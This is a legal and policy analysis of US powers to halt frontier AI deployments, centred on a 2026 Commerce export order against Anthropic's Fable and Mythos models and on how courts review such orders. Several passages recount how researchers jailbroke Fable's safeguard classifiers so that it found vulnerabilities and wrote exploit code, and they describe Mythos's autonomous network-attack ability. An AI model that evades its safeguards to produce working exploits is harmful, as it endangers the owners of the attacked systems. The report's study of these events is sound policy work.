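# Which legal authorities could halt a frontier AI deployment in the United States, and how courts would respond

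## What does the government need in order to stop an AI model from being offered?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The American companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have mostly decided for themselves when to offer them and to whom. No federal agency approves general-purpose AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, and both were offline worldwide within hours. Whether the law supports such a halt depends on what officials want to stop and which power they invoke.

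### What an order would stop

Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or inside the company that built it. In a draft statute, the policy researcher Dean Ball separated "hosted inference" from releases that transfer the model itself, either as a download or inside a device. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The distinction matters because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

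With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the provider owns or rents, and users send requests to those servers over the internet. The provider can end all use by refusing these requests, so an order addressed to one company can be enough to stop the model from being offered. If a cloud company also serves the model, that company has to switch it off too. Businesses that have built products on the model lose access at the same time as everyone else.

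Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, train them further and pass them on. The government can order the developer to take the file down, and perhaps order an American hosting site to do the same, but neither order removes the copies already on other people's machines, many of them abroad. To be of much use, an order has to come before publication. An order that early faces a free-speech objection to prior restraints, which are government orders that stop expression before it appears.

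A developer can also limit a model to selected customers. Anthropic did this with Mythos in the spring of 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) recounts how the company gave access to a small group of private organisations and, after talks with the White House, to the federal government, so that they could take precautions. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. An order ending such access would affect few customers, but those customers may be using the model to repair their defences.

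Last, a company can keep a model for its own staff. Outsiders, including customers, cannot easily tell whether internal use has stopped, and laws about sales or imports have little to apply to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts would treat a system of government approval for AI, considers controls at three points: training, the release of weights, and the opening of hosted access. A control on training would come before any of the forms of deployment described above, including internal use.

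### Where the power has to come from

An official who orders a company to stop offering something must be able to cite a law that allows the order. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the national defence, so a few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued him.

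The government's lawyers based the seizure on the president's constitutional roles as chief executive and commander in chief, not on a statute. Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, but the lawyers conceded that Truman had not met them. They called the procedure in one of these, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

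The Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. The president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property to keep labour disputes from stopping production, and his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed did not make him a lawmaker. Black also noted that Congress had considered and rejected such emergency seizures in 1947.

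Nobody had seriously contested the emergency. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, cited sworn and uncontradicted statements from the Secretary of Defense and other officials about the supply of ammunition to Korea. He objected that the companies' theory left the president powerless just when the need for action was greatest. Black answered that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress "in both good and bad times". By the same reasoning, a judge might accept everything the government says about the danger of an AI model and still find that the official had no power to act on it.

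Lawyers and judges now turn most often to a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought that presidential power rises and falls with what Congress has done. He described three situations:

- **The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress.** His authority is then at its maximum, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president has only his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result is likely to depend on events more than on abstract theory.
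- **The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress.** His power is at its "lowest ebb". A court can uphold him only by holding that Congress has no say over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the "lowest ebb" group because Congress had already provided other ways to handle such a crisis and Truman had used none of them.

An order to stop offering a model is milder than a seizure because the company keeps its property, but it would probably still be unlawful without a statute authorizing it. Black objected that the president had made his own policy and then prescribed how to carry it out, and an order to switch off a model without statutory authority would do the same. A government lawyer will therefore want a statute whose words cover the order.

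If a statute's wording does not quite cover the order, the dispute turns to what Congress meant by its silence. Congress has not enacted a power to halt AI models, but it has not voted one down either, as it did with seizures in 1947. That looks more like Justice Jackson's "zone of twilight". But some of the statutes officials might use contain express exceptions, such as the one for "informational materials" in the main emergency-powers statute. An order that fell within such an exception would be hard to defend as consistent with the will of Congress.

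### How a court would examine the order

When a company sues, the kind of claim it brings determines how closely a judge reviews the government's action. The usual basis is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, under which a court sets aside an agency's action if the agency exceeded its statutory power, skipped a required procedure, or acted arbitrarily. In practice, acting arbitrarily often means that the agency gave no reasoned explanation tied to the evidence it had. The APA does not cover the president, so challengers generally sue the department that carries out his order, much as the steel companies sued Sawyer.

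Congress has exempted some powers, including export control, from the APA. A company challenging the use of such a power may have to ask for ultra vires ("beyond the powers") review, in which the court asks only whether the official plainly exceeded the power granted by law. The company can't win just by showing that the official gave a thin explanation or relied on a debatable reading of the statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass in football, which rarely succeeds.

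A company can also bring constitutional claims. It can argue that an order violates its freedom of speech, that officials denied it due process (fair notice and a chance to respond), or that the president took over the work of Congress, as in *Youngstown*. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so these claims usually remain available even when the company cannot sue under the APA.

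Whichever power the government claims, much will depend on how judges read old statutes, and the Supreme Court has recently made that reading less favourable to agencies. Under the major questions doctrine, the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to use a power of great economic or political significance, and a vague or long-forgotten phrase is not enough. The Court relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that a provision of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

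Mark and Scher concluded that, because of the doctrine and other rules of administrative law, an agency would need new legislation before it could run an approval system for AI models. The government would point out that an order against a single model carries less economic weight than the standing system they had in mind. The company would reply that the legal theory, once accepted, covers every model on the market. The justices have also disagreed about how far the doctrine applies to national security and foreign affairs, which most of the candidate statutes concern.

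The other change came in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended *Chevron* deference, the forty-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute best means, and they give the agency's view weight only to the extent that its reasoning persuades them. If the Commerce Department maintains that letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an "export", a court applying *Loper Bright* would not have to accept that reading.

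The decision has limits. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and courts then check whether the agency stayed within it. Judges also still defer to officials on questions of fact, especially predictions about national security. The Court based its ruling on the text of the APA, so it is less certain that the ruling applies to powers Congress has placed outside that Act.

### What Congress has and has not enacted

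As of early December 2026, no federal statute expressly authorised an agency to license a general-purpose AI model before release or recall one afterwards. One sign of this is that members of Congress were still trying to create such a power. Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

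Stronger proposals came in the autumn. On November 19, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would create emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Senator Adam Schiff followed with the MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service recorded on December 3. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost at once, while most other provisions would wait 18 months.

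Lawyers who searched the existing statutes had come to much the same view. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a Biden-era memorandum, concluded that current law could not support a full system of tracking and licensing, although it identified several statutes that could support parts of one. In May 2026 Ball and Frazier argued that the president lacked authority even to make companies submit models for testing.

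The federal government has nevertheless gone further in practice than statutes provide for. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a formally voluntary testing process. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result de facto licensing, imposed "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which rarely agrees with the Center about regulation, wrote that the order might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice. Several states have also passed laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

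For now, federal officials who want to halt a model must rely on a company's cooperation or on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. These are the main candidates, along with the states' powers.

| Power and statute | Who wields it | What it is written to reach | Used on an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls: Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security | Exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, including release to foreign persons inside the United States | Yes: two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
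| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | President, after declaring a national emergency | Transactions involving a foreign country or national, when the threat arises largely abroad | No known order against an American model; the basis for a 2024 proposal that cloud providers check their foreign customers |
| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | President, after a Commerce investigation | Imports that threaten national security | No known use against a model |
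| Defense Production Act (1950) | President, who has delegated much of it to agencies | Priority for defence contracts, allocation of materials and services, collection of information from industry | Yes, for reporting: a 2023 order, rescinded in 2025, required developers to share safety-test results |
| Section 606(c), Communications Act of 1934 | President, after proclaiming war or a national emergency | Radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation | No |
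| Supply-chain exclusion: defence and federal procurement statutes | Secretary of Defense and other agency heads | Suppliers whose products pose a security risk in government systems | Yes: the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, 2026 |
| Section 5, Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Yes, though not to halt a frontier model: some settlements required companies to delete models built on illegally collected data |
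| State frontier-AI and consumer laws | State officials | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reporting and consumer harm | The frontier laws bind developers; no known order halting a frontier model |
| Official request, with no statute behind it | White House and federal agencies | Whatever the company agrees to | Yes: pre-release testing of frontier models, 2026 |

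## What happened when Commerce restricted two Anthropic models, and did export law allow it?

Export control is the only legal power federal officials have so far used to take a frontier model away from the public. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that, before June 2026, export law had been applied to AI almost entirely through controls on chips.

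### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model publicly.

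A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times beforehand and that officials had not objected. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon warned senior officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Fortune (2026) reported that he also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported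 that at least five more companies called officials that night or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., an Anthropic source told Axios, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not describe. The formal letter came at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m. On Axios' account, the phone call set the 90-minute deadline more than four hours before there was any legal order. Some later summaries, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), attribute the deadline to the letter instead.

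The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the scope as "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included "deemed exports", a legal term for releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was to last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

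That wording did not bar Americans in the United States from using Fable. Anthropic cut them off because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the only safe way to exclude foreigners was to exclude everyone. The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That data might let it obey a similar order without cutting off its American customers.

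### How the controls came off

Anthropic complied and negotiated but did not sue. Its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross attended. The day before, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Commerce first eased the restrictions on June 26, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The list held more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited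 return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter. For a few days, selected customers could use Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable stayed offline for everyone. Presumably officials allowed this because they knew who the Mythos customers were.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable refuse harmless coding requests more often. According to Spencer Fane's account of Lutnick's letter, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if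 circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, gave the administration's version in a post on X on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had jailbroken Fable, meaning it had bypassed the safeguards that separated Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes him as saying the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that senior White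 House officials also called the controls a last resort.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known.

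At the end of June, Anthropic gave a fuller account and conceded a little more. It said Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic said it then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

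Both sides accept that someone got past a safeguard. They disagree about whether this gave access to the abilities that make Mythos unusual, and the government has published no evidence that it did. Anthropic's comparison is the company's own work, but it is specific enough for others to repeat. It covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, though, and an official might reasonably have worried about what other researchers would find.

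The order may also have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it. Semafor reported a related concern about partners too close to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. If either account is right, the government had a reason that fits the law Lutnick cited much better than the jailbreak Amazon found does, because that law concerns foreign military intelligence.

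### What Congress asked and what Kessler answered

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions and asked for answers by June 26 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). One of the four was Ted Lieu, whose own bill would create an emergency power to shut models down. The members asked for the factual basis of the finding about military intelligence, whether other models on the market had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and whether the department had followed the process ECRA requires for new technologies. In August, five Democratic senators were still asking the administration which legal authorities it planned to use and whether it would apply export controls to foreign nationals inside the United States (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

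Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, gave the fullest public explanation at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that no interagency review had preceded the letter. Kessler explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but that BIS does not necessarily consult them before privately telling a company it needs a licence. He would not confirm that Jassy had called the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

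When members pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. That answer is a little awkward for the government because Anthropic reported on June 30 that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, so this assessment doesn't contradict the government's position, but a judge who examined the facts would want to see what CAISI told Lutnick before June 12.

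Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward for testing, which the June executive order on AI describes as voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a named export. It takes effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule. BIS uses these letters fairly often. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes letters to exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment whose Chinese customers might be involved in weapons of mass destruction. HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received letters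 in 2025 about sales to China. In the cases Just Security describes, BIS was worried about particular customers, whereas Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in the world.

He gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a "military-intelligence end use", or with a "military-intelligence end user", in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The provision is narrow even as a measure against spying. The Office of Sen. Wyden complained in a letter that American companies could still legally sell otherwise uncontrolled products to Chinese intelligence agencies, even if they knew the agencies would use them to collect intelligence.

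To justify a ban on every foreigner under that provision, Commerce has to argue that a model open to the whole world will eventually be diverted to Chinese military intelligence, through a false name or a friendly company, so BIS has to control every route. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for a requirement on these grounds that applied regardless of country or use. It is also hard to describe every export to every foreigner as "specific exports", the provision's wording. And Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so most of the people the order newly excluded had no connection with those countries.

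The other ground is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA that covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It allows Commerce to set interim controls, such as notifying a person that an export needs a licence. That makes the power suitable for an urgent letter, and it is not limited to military intelligence. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

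But the interim power applies to technologies the government has already identified as emerging or foundational. ECRA requires an interagency process, with public notice and comment, to identify them, and the House members asked whether Commerce had gone through it. Kessler's testimony did not settle the matter. He may be right that "is informed" letters in general need no interagency review, but this section of the statute has its own process. If the government had not already identified models like Fable, Anthropic could have argued that the interim power was not yet available. Commerce would probably have answered that an interim control is of little use if the department must finish a long public process first.

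### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both provisions let BIS require licenses for exports, re-exports and transfers of things the EAR covers, so Commerce also has to show that Anthropic was exporting something when it answered a foreigner's question.

The EAR cover commodities, software and "technology". ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". Blueprints for a missile part are a simple example. Mayer Brown pointed out that Lutnick never named the item for which Fable and Mythos were necessary. The firm also thought that, if the models were the controlled item, this was the first time Commerce had treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but that word has been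 there since at least 1996 and had nothing to do with AI.

Model weights fit more easily within export law, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 expressly put the weights of advanced models on the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS stopped enforcing it. Dropping the rule did not by itself prevent the June order, because an "is informed" letter can cover an item that isn't on the list. But it left Commerce without any published standard for when a model is dangerous enough to need a licence.

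An export ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the country. With hosted access, users send questions and receive answers, but the weights don't move. BIS addressed similar arrangements in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It said that letting a customer use software over the internet is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found that companies had relied widely on these opinions and that all three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

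The deemed-export rule treats the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Foreign persons include students and workers on visas, but not lawful permanent residents. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, focuses on the word "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. Someone who uses Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer from the model as a release of the model.

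Commerce could say that it now reads its regulations differently. Courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own rules, but in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Supreme Court warned against deferring to a new reading that takes people by surprise. Commerce's new reading would be a strong example, because it overturned more than a decade of published guidance in a letter sent on a Friday evening.

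The EAR also exempt published software. The Harvard essay describes this as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the restrictions, and compares it to the exception for informational materials in the emergency-powers statute. The exemption puts Commerce in a difficult position, even though it seems not to fit because Anthropic has never given the public a copy of either model. If giving someone access to Fable counts as releasing it, Anthropic released it to the general public on June 9, which looks much like publication. Otherwise, there was no deemed export to license. Commerce could reply that software is published only when people can pass it on, which no user of Fable could do. The publication argument is weaker still for Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners.

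### The bill to cover remote access

Members of Congress had already noticed the gap. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). Its sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent time on advanced American chips they are not allowed to buy. Representative Mike Lawler, who introduced the bill, said that under current rules "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Office of Rep. Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026).

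The bill would add remote access to the activities that ECRA allows BIS to license. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection from somewhere other than the item's location. Under a condition quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, officials must determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

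After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It had not become law when Commerce restricted Fable. On June 25, during the shutdown, the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the bill as a way to close a "dangerous loophole" (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026)).

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is fair evidence of how the House understood the law, and it matches what BIS had been telling companies. But it is not conclusive, because judges usually give little weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed, and legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

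### Four users

Suppose that on the evening of June 12 four people want Fable to look for flaws in the same piece of code.

The first is an American citizen in Ohio who uses the model through Anthropic's website. No foreign person is involved and nothing leaves the country, so neither the letter nor the EAR requires a licence. She loses access only because Anthropic cannot tell her apart from the others. If she had been travelling in Canada, the letter might have applied to her too, since Lutnick's wording covered exports "to any destination worldwide" whatever the user's nationality.

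Her classmate in Ohio, an Indian citizen on a student visa, uses the same website. The letter plainly covers him. Because he is in the United States, Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule. But he has received an answer about some code without seeing any part of the model, so under BIS's earlier explanations of "release", Anthropic has not exported the model to him. The rule would not apply to him if he had a green card.

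The third user is a programmer in Toronto. Here the text of the answer does cross the border. If the text is ordinary, the cloud opinions suggest that no controlled export has happened. If it is working attack code, Commerce has a better argument, because the code might itself be controlled technology, and sending it to Canada would then plainly be an export. If Anthropic or a cloud company had instead copied the weights to a server in Canada, it would have sent the model itself abroad.

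The last is a German engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office who works directly with the weights. This access is probably a release, as the Harvard Law Review essay accepts, and Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export law. But Commerce would still have to connect the engineer with military intelligence in a listed country or rely on the emerging-technology provision, whose process is unfinished. Rozenshtein also saw a practical problem, since such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

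So the law is strongest when applied to the few people who handle the weights, and much weaker when applied to the millions who only type questions. The Remote Access Security Act would change the result for the programmer in Toronto. As worded, it would probably also change the result for the student in Ohio if the servers were somewhere else, although its sponsors talked mostly about adversaries abroad.

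### The best case for Commerce

Rozenshtein's most useful argument for the government is that a model's answers may themselves be "technology" under the EAR. If technology means information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the EAR control some software and equipment for cyberattacks, then an answer explaining how to carry out such an attack may qualify. The answer is clearly released, because the user reads all of it, and it leaves the United States if the user is in Toronto.

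This would justify a control on dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves. He named no category of output and no controlled item that the outputs would help someone build. Most of what Fable writes has nothing to do with cyberattacks. Users have at most potential access to an answer that nobody has asked for yet, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. Anthropic's tests also matter, because if Claude Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, it is harder to call Fable's version "necessary" for anything.

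Commerce could also base an argument on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If a rival can rebuild much of a model from its answers, the argument would go, then providing those answers is similar to handing over the technology.

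The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. People write and read source code, and machines run object code. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule leaves object code out. By the same logic, Anthropic does not release its model just by giving answers that a rival could use to imitate it. Distillation differs in that it can be automated and may be far more valuable to a foreign laboratory. It also takes very large numbers of queries, though, which gives Commerce a reason to restrict bulk use but hardly a reason to cut off ordinary users.

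The remaining justification is prevention, and Rozenshtein thought a ban on all foreign access would have to rest on it. If Anthropic's filters did not work, Commerce could not know in advance which foreign users would obtain something dangerous, so it could be sure of stopping them only by blocking all foreign users. Hoefer adds that no government can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Judges often accept such predictions from national security officials.

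However, the argument depends on how badly the safeguards had failed, which is disputed. It also addresses only whether a broad control was sensible. A good reason to prevent all foreign use does not make that use an export, just as a real shortage of steel did not give President Truman the power to seize the mills.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote that on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He had distinguished between restrictions on the weights, on dangerous outputs, and on any use of the running model. The letter covered the last of these, where he had found the law least clear. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". That seems right, and Anthropic would have had the stronger argument about hosted access based on the wording of the regulations. It is less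 clear whether that would have been enough to win under the narrow ultra vires review that may apply to export controls. The question came before a judge only because a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23.

### What BIS has done since

BIS returned to remote access in November 2026 with a rule about chips that took effect on November 19. According to the BIS (2026) announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced computing equipment in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. The rule also added licence requirements for shipments of such equipment to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and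 Thailand.

The rule avoids the problem with the June letter. A chip in a Malaysian data centre is a physical object that someone exported, or wants to export, and BIS has long set conditions on how foreign buyers use such things. It can therefore restrict what the data centre does for Chinese customers without claiming that renting out computing time is an export. BIS has no obvious equivalent basis for restricting Fable when it runs on servers in Virginia, because no item has gone abroad.

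For models themselves, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list for items that no other entry covers. BIS would have to publish the technical features that made a model subject to control, so every developer would know which models were covered. By early December 2026, no such listing had appeared, and no second letter restricting an AI model had become public. But these letters are private, and people outside the government learned of the first one mainly because a product with hundreds of millions of users disappeared overnight. A letter about a model still in testing could easily go unnoticed.

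## How have courts treated challenges to export controls and company blacklists?

Anthropic never asked a judge to review Lutnick's letter. The closest precedents are lawsuits by companies, most of them Chinese, over American blacklists. Their success has depended heavily on which department they sued. Several companies have beaten the Pentagon in court over its lists of Chinese military companies, which are subject to the APA. The APA does not apply to most export control decisions. *Out of Control*, a law review article on the reach of American export rules over goods made abroad, calls lawsuits against those rules "relative long shots".

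### What remains without the APA

For export controls, 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a) exempts "functions exercised" under ECRA from the APA's provisions on judicial review, apart from two exceptions that have played no part in the blacklist cases. That leaves challengers with constitutional claims and ultra vires review.

Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set out the test for ultra vires claims in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). The challenger must show that Congress did not expressly rule out review, that there is no other way to bring the claim, and that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. Katsas did not rest his decision on ECRA's explicit exemption, perhaps because it rules out only APA review, and focused instead on the need for a clear prohibition.

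The companies in the case argued for a less demanding test, since Congress had withdrawn only one kind of review. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument, as it had eleven days earlier in a case brought by FedEx. Katsas added that courts owe the executive extra deference on foreign policy and national security. He also described ultra vires review as more favourable to the government than *Chevron* was, so the end of *Chevron* deference probably did little to help companies in this position.

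### The Entity List and *Changji Esquel*

The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence that is usually refused. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides who goes on it. The committee can add a party by majority vote if "specific and articulable facts" give reasonable cause to believe that the party is involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. The party can ask in writing to be removed, but removal takes a unanimous vote. Because the list is for foreign parties, BIS could use it to cut off Anthropic's overseas customers but not to restrict Anthropic itself.

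Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the United States has found that the government imprisons Uyghurs and forces them to work. In July 2020, Commerce listed Changji and ten other companies, stating that Changji used forced labour. Changji denied this, petitioned Commerce without success, and then sued. The district court refused a preliminary injunction in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2021), and the company appealed.

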